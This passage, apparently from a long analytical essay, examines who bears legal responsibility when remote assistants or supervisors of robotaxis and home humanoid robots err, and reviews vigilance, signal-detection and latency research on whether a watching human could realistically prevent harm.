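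Waymo's letter to Markey gives a fuller argument. The car may send a question even when it could confidently proceed, and it keeps driving while it waits. Because an answer takes seconds, the car cannot rely on one to avoid a collision. When the answer arrives, the software checks it against current conditions. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays following an agent's suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. Waymo says it tests this ability to reject unsafe paths before every software release.

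If all of this works as described, it is a good answer to Koopman for many requests. An agent who suggests a way around a parked van is not instructing the car to hit the cyclist behind it. But the letter does not report how often the cars follow unsafe advice. The cyclist video shows the car rejecting a path it could see was blocked, but not what happens when the car requests guidance on something it could not see or understand.

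Waymo supports its argument with two industry documents. The first is J3016, the SAE International standard best known for its levels of driving automation. As Gallun told Yoshida, J3016 defines a remote driver as someone who can operate the vehicle without sitting at its controls. A remote assistant gives guidance when the automated system meets a situation it cannot handle, but does not perform the driving task. The second document is the best practice that Aurora helped to draft, published by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a group of companies. It draws the same distinction. The auditing company TÜV SÜD checked Waymo's operation in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the AVSC document.

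The audit is useful evidence that Waymo's agents do what the AVSC calls assistance. It cannot establish whether someone doing that work owes a duty of care. Koopman points out that safety is outside the scope of J3016 and that its drafters did not have legal duties in mind.

The boundary between the definitions is also less clear than it looks. Under J3016, monitoring the road is part of driving. Yet one of Gallun's examples of remote assistance is confirming that an object in the road is an empty bag and that the car can proceed. Recognising the bag therefore seems to count as driving when the car does it but as providing information when a person does it. This may be a sensible way to describe how the system works, but it is little help to someone injured because the remote assistant mistook another object for a bag.

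J3016 has no separate term for a remote supervisor. A person responsible for watching the road might be performing part of the driving task, but a person who only watches a screen and waits for an alert has no defined driving role.

Waymo rejected Markey's comparison of remote operators to airline dispatchers because dispatchers actively monitor a flight throughout. But by Waymo's description, dispatchers, who do not fly the aircraft, are also responsible for routing around weather and for mechanical oversight. That tends to support the idea that someone can share responsibility for safety without being at the controls.

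### When the law names the software

Some states have put the adviser view, or something close to it, into statute. Gallun cites Texas as a state that declares the automated driving system to be the operator. In her account, claims based on a driver's conduct then give way to claims about the product or the company's business as a whole. Koopman objects that Oklahoma makes the computer responsible for traffic violations even though a computer is not a legal person and cannot be held accountable.

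A model law that American states can adopt avoids part of the problem by leaving remote driving out. According to ATPRC's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2021), a University of Alabama policy paper, automated operation under the model law ends only when a human driver or operator ends it, even if the vehicle's software has failed. An operator who answers one question and disconnects would presumably leave the vehicle under automated operation, even if her answer was wrong. The model law does allow for a remote driver taking over.

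Gallun says statutes of this kind leave remote assistance in a "gray zone". The statutes were written to decide who is driving when no human is in the car, and they do not clearly settle what happens when a remote human gives the car a wrong answer.

### What seven companies told Markey

According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Markey sent his fourteen questions on 3 February, a day before the hearing. He asked about the operators' powers, locations, licences and working hours, and whether their advice had contributed to any crash or near miss, but not who would be legally responsible if it did.

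The companies were less forthcoming about delays and accidents than about their vehicles' ability to reject bad advice. The table lists one-way delays between vehicle and operator, taken from the letters and follow-up correspondence with Markey's office.

| Company | Signal delay | Has remote assistance contributed to a crash or near miss? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Repeated that its staff only advise |
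| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms | Withheld as confidential; referred Markey to federal crash data |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | No direct answer; claimed no at-fault incidents in 1.7 million miles |
| Tesla | Not given | No answer |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | Withheld as confidential |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 ms | Said its federal crash reports would show it |

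Tesla's reply is the closest to the driver view. When a car asks for help, Tesla's operators are "responsible for ensuring safe trip progression" and may change the car's path or nudge it forwards or backwards. As a last resort, an operator can take direct control, but only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less. She can then drive it at up to 10 mph, which is fast enough to seriously injure a pedestrian. While in direct control, she is a remote driver under either view.

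Waymo's unused 2 mph prompt, which is meant to get a stopped car off a fast road, is harder to classify. The company does not consider it remote driving, but it closely resembles the "go" button in Koopman's shuttle.

May Mobility's operators cannot steer or brake, but they can approve a choice that takes the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". A person who approves such an exception surely has some role in safety, even if the software checks the manoeuvre again. Koopman makes a related point to Yoshida, that companies deny their operators affect safety, then praise the operators' clean driving records and close supervision. This praise is some evidence that operators affect safety, but it is not conclusive, because Markey had specifically asked about licences and drunkenness, and a careful employer might screen staff even if their mistakes would only cause delays.

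When the report came out on 31 March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) accused the companies of "a stunning lack of transparency". In a letter to the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Markey (2026) called the industry "resistant to meaningful accountability" and in urgent need of federal oversight. His report criticises Waymo for letting its staff in the Philippines work with local driving licences, and concludes that each company has set its own limits on delay because no federal standard exists.

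The complaint about licences is reasonable for anyone who interprets American road signs, although Waymo says it trains its overseas agents in local road rules. The evidence on delay is weaker. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable figure for assistance. A quarter-second delay matters much less when the car has already stopped and will check its surroundings again before moving. It would matter more to someone steering a Tesla remotely, but Tesla gave no figure for its delay.

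Markey's best evidence against the adviser view is the Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus, which shows that the software does not always reject unsafe advice. The companies have not published the numbers needed to show how often this happens, and one case is not enough to tell.

His report falls between the two views. It accepts that most remote operators do not control steering or braking, but argues that their influence over the vehicle justifies holding them to the standards usually applied to drivers. It leaves open who should pay for their mistakes.

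### How each view goes wrong

The driver view can put too much blame on the operator. In his earlier essay, Koopman imagines a badly paid teenager abroad who has had one day of training and has never driven. He is tired and slightly high, and he will be reprimanded if he doesn't respond before a call-centre timer runs out, which it is about to do. A robotaxi sends him a query about a vague shape on a crossing at night. He presses "proceed", and the car kills a pedestrian.

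The teenager was careless, but his employer chose the timer, the training and the pay, and decided that someone like him should answer such a question. A court that asked only what a driver should have done could miss the employer's part in the harm. Koopman warns that making assistants answerable for their advice could turn them into moral crumple zones. He later argues, in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026), that the assistant and the employer should both be accountable, but only to the degree that they "avoidably contributed to harm". This limit removes much of the unfairness, provided the court looks closely at what the operator could have avoided.

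The adviser view can instead leave the victim without a remedy. If the injured cyclist complains about the operator's wrong answer, the company replies that she was only advising. He cannot sue the software, because it is not a legal person. He can claim that the product was defective, but the manufacturer may reply that the software behaved as designed and that the operator gave it bad information, which returns him to his first complaint.

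*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) uses "agency laundering" for a wrong that can arise when people use technology in making decisions and so obscure their responsibility for the result. Koopman's "laundering" is a specific version, in which a human mistake passes through an AI system and is then treated as nobody's. A company may do this unintentionally, adopting the adviser description because engineers find it accurate and discovering its legal advantages later.

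Koopman claims that if his teenager were in Central America and the robotaxi in Oklahoma, there would be "literally nobody responsible" for the death. He also writes that companies deploying these systems are immune to negligence claims. He says he is not a lawyer, and both statements are probably too strong. Gallun includes negligent deployment among the claims that victims may still bring, and a company that puts someone with one day of training in charge of such questions would be an obvious target for that claim. A job title or an engineering standard also does not cancel a duty of care that a court would otherwise recognise.

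His warning is more convincing for traffic offences and crimes, since the police cannot meaningfully fine a computer and would have trouble reaching an operator abroad. In a civil case, the more likely problem is cost, because the cyclist may have to pay for a long argument about which kind of claim he has before anyone examines whether the operator looked at the picture properly.

Operators can still be penalized under the adviser view. Waymo describes its remote agents as advisers rather than drivers, but an agent who makes a mistake immediately loses her certification. If a company can trace a mistake to an individual well enough to discipline her, it can also help the victim trace it to her.

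### A robot with no driver

Neither view can rely on a statute for humanoids, because no law defines a humanoid's driver. Yet humanoids are already entering homes. Ingold (2026) reports in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* that Figure AI placed its third-generation humanoid in homes for testing in late 2025, and that Unitree sells a home-capable model for $4,900.

Driver laws decide who needs a licence and who is fined for running a red light, so much of what they do would be pointless for a robot in a dining room. If the robot's arm hit the customer's father, he would rely mainly on ordinary negligence and product liability, and no court would need to decide whether anyone was "driving". The maker of a humanoid also could not argue, as a robotaxi company can, that a statute names the software as operator.

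The driver view fits remote control well, as when a 1X employee moves the NEO robot's arm through a headset. The adviser view fits some kinds of assistance. Suppose an operator looks at a clear picture of a room and approves a path to the left of a table, and three seconds later a man leans into that path. The operator was careful, and only the robot could have detected him in time. Her approval was advice if the robot keeps checking for people as it moves. If the robot instead carries out the approved movement without checking again, the developer has made her approval a command and should not be able to blame her for failing to predict what the man would do.

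Koopman's argument is harder to transfer because it depends on the traffic light. Everyone on a road knows what a red light means, so going through one is a clear mistake. No equally familiar rule sets how close a robot carrying plates may pass to a seated man. A court would have to use the company's instructions, expert evidence and common sense to work out what a careful operator would do. The father would also lack some of the practical help that road law provides, such as Alabama's compulsory $2 million of insurance cover and the crash reports that robotaxi companies file with the federal regulator.

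In the original dining-room example, though, the operator sent no command and gave no advice. She was supervising eight homes and did not press the stop button. The adviser view does little to help her, because nobody asked her anything. Koopman would hold the supervisor of his shuttle responsible because her job was to press "stop" when the software made a mistake. That is fair only if a person can do the job, and the dining-room operator's job was to watch eight robots that almost never do anything wrong and notice when one is about to.

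## Can a person who only watches stay alert?

Almost anyone can watch a screen closely for a few minutes. Over longer periods, people miss more of what they are looking for, especially when it is rare. Psychologists have measured this since the 1940s, mostly with radar operators, pilots and drivers, so their results may not apply directly to a person watching household robots.

### The work that automation leaves over

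In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and people do both badly. Watching is hard because so little happens. Taking over requires practised skill and knowledge of what the process is currently doing, and operators lose both while the machine does the work. Bainbridge also pointed out that companies install automation because it does the job better than operators, then ask operators to judge whether it is doing the job properly.

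*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) applies her argument to drivers who supervise partly automated cars. It cites interviews by Chu and colleagues with 26 safety drivers, who coped partly by doing more than watching. They braked and steered when they expected trouble, took over early, and relied on what other drivers had told them about the car. A supervisor with eight homes and a stop button has fewer ways to do this. Such workarounds can also hide a system's faults from its maker, because a failure that the driver prevents may never be recorded.

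### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen searching for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for long stretches, waiting for a blip. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips as the flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He built a test in which a pointer moved around a dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double step, which the volunteer had to report. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter about tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

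Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement. According to the same chapter, it is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. In very demanding tasks, the decline can begin within the first few minutes.

How much people miss depends heavily on the task. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, compares three early experiments with about 30 signals an hour. In one, people detected about 85% of the signals at the start and about 75% by the end. In the other two, detection fell from around 70% to just above 50%. The starting level matters as much as the decline, since people in those two experiments missed nearly a third of the signals before they had time to tire.

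Mackworth could reduce or even remove the decline by interrupting people with a telephone call, giving them a half-hour break, or telling them how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, so a deployer whose main precaution is an instruction to stay alert is probably doing little to prevent the decline.

Watching can also be stressful and tiring. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a three-hour experiment in which stress hormones rose both in people who only had to notice lights getting brighter and in people who were busy operating buttons, levers and pedals. In another experiment, volunteers' ratings of their own fatigue rose by 120% over 40 minutes. An operator who says she is exhausted after a quiet shift may well be telling the truth.

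### Drivers with nothing to do

Supervising an automated car is much more like a robot operator's job than what Mackworth's volunteers did. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) put people in a simulated car that drove itself for 40 minutes and asked them to look out for hazards on the road. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to the ones they detected. Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018) reports that they detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning.

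Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes how the same three researchers then tested what makes the task harder. Sixty licensed drivers, most of them students, sat in a simulator while the car drove along a straight road in fog. They passed other cars waiting at junctions and had to press a button whenever one stuck out into their lane, a danger the automation supposedly could not detect. About one waiting car in nineteen did. Each was visible for about a third of a second. Some drivers passed one every two seconds and others one every four. The waiting cars alternated between left and right for half of the drivers and appeared on a random side for the rest.

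Even in the first ten minutes, the best group detected only about 88% of the dangerous cars. Detection fell by 7% to 21% over the whole drive, depending on the group, mostly between the first and second ten minutes. Drivers did worse when the cars came faster and when they could not tell which side to look at. Although they only had to watch and occasionally press a button, they rated the work as mentally demanding and frustrating.

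People also tire while driving, so this evidence doesn't by itself show that watching is worse. Greenlee later compared the two in a simulator. Drivers' performance held steady over time when they drove manually, but with partial automation they became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues tested drivers on real roads in four production cars, including a Tesla Model 3. Performance on a detection task also declined more steeply when the automation was on. This result is hard to dismiss as a quirk of simulators, but the detection task was added to the driving, so it measured spare attention rather than whether drivers would have missed a pedestrian.

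A person in a moving car can feel it brake and could be hurt if it crashes. The operator in the dining-room example has neither the sensation nor the danger to keep her attention on the robot, so comparing her to a driver may well overstate how alert she would stay.

### Reliable machines and rare failures

People become less alert the longer they watch. They also check a machine less when it has worked well so far, which researchers call automation complacency. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment. Volunteers did a simplified version of a pilot's work, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They had to step in if the system missed a fault. They caught only about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths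 when its reliability kept switching between high and low.

The difference largely disappeared when volunteers had nothing to do except check the gauges. Complacency in this experiment was therefore mainly a matter of how people divided their attention. It is sensible for a person with three tasks to spend less time checking the one that seems to run well on its own, until that task fails. The word "complacency" makes this sound like a moral failing, which is unfortunate when the operator's conduct is in dispute. An operator in Manila who puts on a headset to pick up a fallen can remotely has to make the same choice about the robots she leaves unwatched.

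People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they are not tired and have not come to trust a machine. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People searching for something they rarely find stop looking sooner, and Wolfe's later experiments suggest that they also need stronger evidence before they report it.

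One in a hundred is still much more frequent than what a household-robot operator would see, because a company could not sell a robot that swung its arm at someone once in every hundred trips to the table. As developers remove the common failures, the operator has to watch for rarer ones and gets less practice at recognising them.

The operator may also notice that something is wrong and not understand it. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had volunteers make driving decisions with varying amounts of help from a computer, which then broke down. After the breakdown, those who had left the decisions entirely to the computer took longer to decide than those who had been deciding for themselves all along. They could still report what was on the display, but understood less of what it meant. Volunteers who had kept part of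 the decision did better.

In the dining room, the operator might see the plates, the arm and the father clearly but not realise that the robot is about to turn. A crane driver moving the same load would know where it was going next, but the operator did not plan the robot's route and has not been following it.

### How many failures should a good operator miss?

Signal detection theory can be used to calculate how many misses to expect from someone who is doing everything right. Radar engineers and psychologists developed it to measure separately how well a person can tell signals from non-signals and how willing she is to say she has seen a signal. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for household robots.

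Suppose an operator has to judge whether a robot's arm is dangerous each time it passes close to a person. We can represent how dangerous each pass seems to her as a number. This number averages 0 for harmless passes and d′ (pronounced "d-prime") for dangerous ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The larger d′ is, the easier it is to tell the two kinds apart. Some harmless passes will seem worse than some dangerous ones, so she has to choose a threshold, x, and press the stop button whenever the number exceeds it.

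An impression of strength x is exp(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely to come from a dangerous pass as from a harmless one. It is worth pressing the button once that ratio exceeds β, which is the odds against a failure multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a miss. Solving for x gives the best threshold:

x = ln(β)/d′ + d′/2

She then catches a share 1 − Φ(x − d′) of the dangerous passes and needlessly stops a share 1 − Φ(x) of the harmless ones, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose one pass in 1,000 is dangerous, so the odds against a dangerous pass are 999 to 1.

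| How well she can tell passes apart | Cost of a miss compared with a needless stop | Dangerous passes caught | Needless stops per 1,000 harmless passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2.5 | Equal | 6.5% | 0.03 |
| d′ = 2.5 | 100 times as high | 63% | 15 |
| d′ = 2.5 | 1,000 times as high | 89% | 106 |
| d′ = 2.0 | 100 times as high | 44% | 16 |

The operator in the first row would hardly ever press the button. That would be the right policy if a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, because nearly everything that looks dangerous is harmless. The second row is more realistic because it treats a miss, which means a plate hits someone in the face, as worse than a false alarm. The operator in this row is alert, has good eyesight and sets her threshold perfectly, but she still misses 37% of the dangerous passes.

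The operator could catch more dangerous passes by stopping the robots more often. If the eight homes together produce 240 close passes an hour, the threshold in the second row leads to about four needless stops an hour, and the one in the third row to about 25. Customers would probably not keep a robot that froze that often. Her employer usually decides how many needless stops are acceptable, and so decides, in effect, how many dangerous passes she will miss. If the company doubled the penalty for a needless stop in the second row, the best threshold would rise and she would catch 52% of dangerous passes instead of 63%.

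A more reliable robot lowers the operator's hit rate. Suppose the developer improves the software until only one pass in 100,000 is dangerous, and a miss still counts as 100 times as bad as a needless stop. The improvement cancels out the extra weight on misses, and the operator's best hit rate drops back to about 6.5%. People in the house are still much safer. In 100,000 passes she would miss about one dangerous pass, compared with about 37 of the 100 dangerous passes before. But almost all of that safety comes from the robot, so a company that still advertised "human supervision" as a separate protection would be claiming too much.

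An injury is arguably worse than 100 needless stops, or even 10,000. If the operator treats an injury as 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the hit rate with the improved robot returns to 63%. But the operator has to keep believing in that ratio through months in which every stop turns out to be needless and annoys a customer.

### Three explanations for the decline

If the operator's d′ falls from 2.5 to 2.0 during her shift and she adjusts her threshold as well as she can, her hit rate drops from 63% to 44%, as the last row of the table shows. A fall of that size is realistic. In a 1977 review quoted by Klein and Feltmate, John Swets, one of the theory's developers, put the drop in d′ at around 20% in the experiments that found one. But Swets did not think such a drop was common, and researchers still disagree about what goes wrong when people watch for a long time.

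One explanation is that watching uses up limited mental resources faster than people can replace them, so the operator actually becomes worse at telling danger from safety. Greenlee and his colleagues favour this account because their drivers did worse when there was more to inspect and it was harder to know where to look. This evidence is only suggestive. If demanding work uses up mental resources faster, performance should also fall more steeply over time in the demanding conditions. On average it did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

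Another explanation is boredom. The operator's eyes or thoughts drift away, and for a few seconds she is not watching. *Underload on the Road*, a review of partly automated driving, argues that vigilance is more likely to decline during undemanding tasks. *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, a simulator study from the Technical University of Munich, also treats monotony as a cause in its own right. The remedy for boredom is to give the operator more to do, which is the opposite of the remedy for overload. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload visual behavior and engagement*, note that vigilance can suffer when workload is too high or too low, so boredom may explain lapses in some control rooms or at some hours, and overload may explain the others.

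The operator may also be as attentive as before but need more evidence before she reports a signal. People tend to start a watch expecting more signals than they get. As they learn how rare signals are, they raise their threshold for reporting one, which is correct under the formula above. In 1978 the psychologist Angus Craig analyzed 30 experiments and found strong support for this explanation. Greenlee's second experiment may also have led participants to raise their threshold, because one car in ten was dangerous in the practice drive but only about one in nineteen in the real one.

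False alarms can help distinguish these explanations, because operators who miss equally often may differ in how many needless stops they make. In the fall from 63% to 44%, if the operator's d′ has dropped and she has adjusted her threshold, she will still make about 16 needless stops per 1,000 harmless passes. If her d′ has stayed at 2.5 and her threshold has risen, she will make about 4. If she is as good as ever while she watches but is not watching 30% of the time, she will make about 10.

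A stricter threshold can look like a loss of sensitivity, because many experiments produce so few false alarms that the number can barely fall any further. Thomson and colleagues demonstrated this in 2016 by asking people to spot the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. They added the names of other animals, such as ones without four legs, as decoys that could cause false alarms. When they analyzed only the responses to targets and decoys, people's thresholds had risen over time but their sensitivity had not fallen.

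An unmistakable signal is a better test for lapses. If a robot falls over in the middle of the screen and the operator does nothing, she was not looking or not taking in what she saw. Neither a strict threshold nor slightly duller perception is a good explanation for missing something so obvious. McCarley and Yamani used this idea in 2021 by varying the strength of the signals, and found evidence of all three mechanisms. But when other researchers applied the same method to a larger data set, the apparent loss of sensitivity turned out to be lapses. The safest reading seems to be Klein and Feltmate's conclusion that several causes usually operate together, in proportions that depend on the task.

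Who could have prevented a miss depends on its cause. An operator has some control over whether she looks at her phone, but much less over whether her mind wanders after forty quiet minutes. Her employer largely sets the rewards and penalties that change her threshold for responding.

### What a missed failure says about the operator

A person can take reasonable care and still miss things. In the second row of the table, the best possible operator misses more than a third of dangerous passes. If one of those passes injures somebody, the miss alone is weak evidence that she did her job badly.

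We can roughly estimate how weak this evidence is. Suppose one operator in ten is careless and misses 95% of dangerous passes, while the other nine are careful and miss 37%. Out of 1,000 dangerous passes spread evenly among them, the careless operator would miss 95 and the careful ones 333. Learning that the operator missed the arm would therefore raise the probability that she was careless from 10% to about 22%, but careful operators would still account for most of the misses. These figures are also invented, and the result would be different if careful operators hardly ever missed anything.

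A record of what she was doing would be better evidence of carelessness than the fact that she did not press the button. It could show that she had muted an alarm, was watching television or had left her chair. Eye-tracking could show that she had not looked at the dining room for ten minutes, but not whether she was careless or was looking at the other seven homes, as her job required. Even camera footage of her looking straight at the screen would not show whether she took in what was there.

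A recording of the accident can mislead in another way. Suppose a court watches a ten-second clip of the arm swinging towards the father. The viewers expect something to happen, and they have not just spent an hour watching nothing happen. If they put the chance of danger at 50%, had the same d′ of 2.5 as the operator and weighed misses against false alarms as she did in the second row, they would catch more than 99% of dangerous passes. They might sincerely conclude that anyone could have seen the danger. A fairer test would hide the clip among several hours of ordinary footage and ask other trained operators to watch all of it.

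If a careful operator can be expected to miss a third of dangerous passes, the deployer could have learned this before relying on her to prevent injuries.

### Are the experiments too dull?

A control-room operator's performance can't be predicted directly from Mackworth's 1948 graph. His volunteers watched a pointer on a dial, while an operator has several live pictures, messages from colleagues, and robots that need her help. She is also paid, trained and responsible for what happens, whereas many of the volunteers in these vigilance experiments were students earning course credit.

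The objection applies to driving research too. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance decrement and the tasks researchers had used to study vigilance in drivers. Instructions and conditions also differed considerably between simulators and real roads. Szalma and colleagues found that people's detection remained stable when they moved through a realistic three-dimensional scene, and argued that the decrement is partly a product of artificial displays. Detection did decline in Greenlee's simulated drives, which were realistic in the same sense, so realism alone does not seem to protect people. But his drives used a foggy road with a car at every junction, which is not typical of driving.

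Interruptions are probably the biggest difference in the operator's favour. A short break or even a telephone call restored the attention of Mackworth's volunteers. In a 1958 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. The shop-robot operators in Manila are interrupted whenever a robot drops something, so their attention may hold up better over a shift than the clock test would suggest. But each interruption also takes them away from the other robots for a minute or two.

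Experiments with complicated displays have had mixed results. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that when the psychologist Jack Adams and his colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours, their performance declined little or not at all, but they missed many signals throughout. In another experiment, people watched three displays at once, and their performance declined from the first signal. An operator with eight screens might miss a lot from the start of the evening, yet might not get noticeably worse as it goes on.

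Real work is harder than the laboratory in other ways. The early experiments that Klein and Feltmate compare had about 30 signals an hour, and Greenlee's second study had between 48 and 96. Someone supervising household robots might go for weeks without seeing a dangerous failure. If Wolfe's results carry over, that should make her more likely to miss these failures when they happen. Laboratory volunteers also know that the experimenter has planted something for them to find, while an operator may reasonably come to expect no failure on a given day.

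The problem began outside the laboratory, when Mackworth tried to explain why trained airmen at war were missing submarines. The National Academies chapter describes a later study in which soldiers spent three hours on simulated sentry duty, standing in a foxhole position and watching a realistic scene for enemy silhouettes. They detected targets more slowly over time, and the researchers suggested limiting sentry duty to an hour or less. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* measured vigilance in professional air traffic controllers doing realistic work, and cites an earlier finding that detection fell by 15% in 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

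Direct research on remote operators is newer, and much of it doesn't address whether a person who only watches can stay alert. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road* (2026) cites studies of the workplaces, displays and mental workload of people who assist automated vehicles, but those people mostly answer requests. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) comes closer to supervision. Its volunteers monitored simulated ground and aerial vehicles for hazards that could appear in 8 positions around the ground vehicle or 14 around the aircraft. They received the information on screens, through a vibrating device worn on the body, or both, and reported what they had noticed after every trial. This design works well for comparing warning displays but is less suited to finding out what a supervisor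 notices after an uneventful hour, because the volunteers had to report so often.

The exact shape of Mackworth's curve should therefore carry little weight in an argument about a robot operator. It cannot show that she must have been inattentive after 30 minutes or alert after 10. The finding that people miss a sizeable share of rare failures is much better supported, since it appears in studies of people monitoring dials, luggage, gauges and roads, often from the first few minutes. A deployer that assigns someone to watch robots for long periods should expect such misses. It could measure them fairly cheaply by showing recorded failures on its operators' screens and counting how many they catch.

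## Could an alert operator have prevented the harm?

Even if the operator in the dining-room example is rested, attentive and already looking at the right screen when something goes wrong, she could be too late to prevent the harm. The picture reaches her after a delay, she needs time to work out what it means, her command takes time to reach the robot, and the robot takes time to stop.

The timing could decide the father's negligence claim. If nobody could have pressed the button in time, the operator's failure to press it did not cause the injury, even if the operator was asleep.

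### Less than a second

Suppose the robot is moving at 1 metre per second, a slow walking pace, when someone steps into its path 1.5 metres ahead. It can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.25 metres to stop. That leaves 1.25 metres, or 1.25 seconds, before it has to start braking. If the delays in the video and the stop command add up to 0.4 seconds, the operator has 0.85 seconds to notice the person, understand the danger, decide what to do and press the button.

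In general, if the person appears at distance d, the robot moves at speed v and brakes at rate a, and the system delay is s, the time left for the human is:

t = d/v − v/(2a) − s

The table shows how much the answer changes with the circumstances. All of the numbers are illustrative.

| Speed (m/s) | Distance at which the person appears (m) | System delay (s) | Time left for the operator (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
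| 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2.48 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | None |

Halving the robot's speed nearly triples the operator's time.

An operator who is slightly late can still soften the collision, but in the first row this window lasts only a quarter of a second. She prevents the collision if she takes 0.85 seconds. If she takes 1 second, the robot hits the person at about 0.77 metres per second, and if she takes 1.1 seconds, it hits at full speed.

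She has even less time in the original accident. If the arm is 40 centimetres from the father's face and swinging at 1 metre per second, it reaches him in 0.4 seconds. With the same system delay, her command would arrive as the arm hit him, even if she reacted instantly.

### Where the system delay comes from

Engineers measure video delay from "glass to glass", meaning from the camera lens to the operator's screen. In *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), a light flashed in front of the camera every two seconds, and a sensor taped to the monitor recorded when the flash appeared there. Most of the delays were between 150 and 160 milliseconds, and a 5G network would typically add another 18 to 20. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports a slightly longer average of 202 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 32. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers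 about 1.7 metres in that time, and the paper describes remote driving as safe only below 20 km/h.

A command takes time to have a physical effect, which adds to the video delay. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) measured both delays in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*. To measure the command delay, they attached motion sensors to the operator's steering wheel and the car's, then turned the operator's wheel and timed how long the car's took to respond. Over commercial 4G and 5G networks in Luxembourg, the two delays together averaged about 500 milliseconds. The command delay accounted for up to 60% of that, so a company that quotes only its video delay may be leaving out more than half of the total.

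A household robot's delay could be shorter than this, because some of the command delay came from the car's steering mechanism, which a stop button would not use. It could also be longer, because the test car was parked and its operator was in a nearby building rather than on another continent. Waymo's overseas staff work with an average of about a tenth of a second more delay than its American staff, and the delay is sometimes longer than average.

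Provost and colleagues cite one study in which remote driving got worse once the delay passed 100 milliseconds and became unacceptable after 500, and another that recommended a maximum of 170. Those limits apply to continuous steering, where a late picture makes the operator overcorrect. For someone with only a stop button, the delay reduces the time she has to react. Even at Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car would travel about 2.2 metres during a half-second delay. Futurism, reporting on Tesla's letter to Markey, relays Wired's warning that network delay and an incomplete view make direct remote control risky.

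### How quickly people take over

A person waiting for a light to come on can press a button about a quarter of a second after it does. The operator's task is harder because she has to notice that the father has moved, realise that his head and the robot's arm are heading for the same place, and decide that this is not one of the many harmless near passes she sees every evening.

Studies of drivers taking over from automated cars usually time these steps together. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of this research, reports average takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds in individual studies, and the mean of those averages is 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, averages by manufacturer ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Drivers generally responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they had been doing something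 else, especially something mentally demanding.

The fastest of these averages would fit within the operator's 0.85 seconds, but the overall average of 2.72 seconds is more than three times that long. If the operator took 2.72 seconds to react, the robot would need to detect the person about 3.4 metres away or walk at less than half its speed.

The operator might react faster than these drivers, because pressing a button is simpler than taking hold of a steering wheel and choosing where to go. But the operator might also react more slowly, because the drivers were sitting in the car and it usually alerted them that they had to take over. The dining-room robot gives no alert because its software has not detected a problem.

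Remote takeovers of cars are usually designed so that the operator does not have to react quickly to prevent harm. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a process, based on interviews with experts, in which the vehicle recognises a problem and notifies the operator while bringing itself to a safe state, typically a standstill. The operator then connects, studies the scene and takes over. If she needs ten seconds to understand the scene, the passengers are simply delayed by ten seconds. Times measured in this kind of takeover are therefore poor evidence of whether she could stop a moving robot in time.

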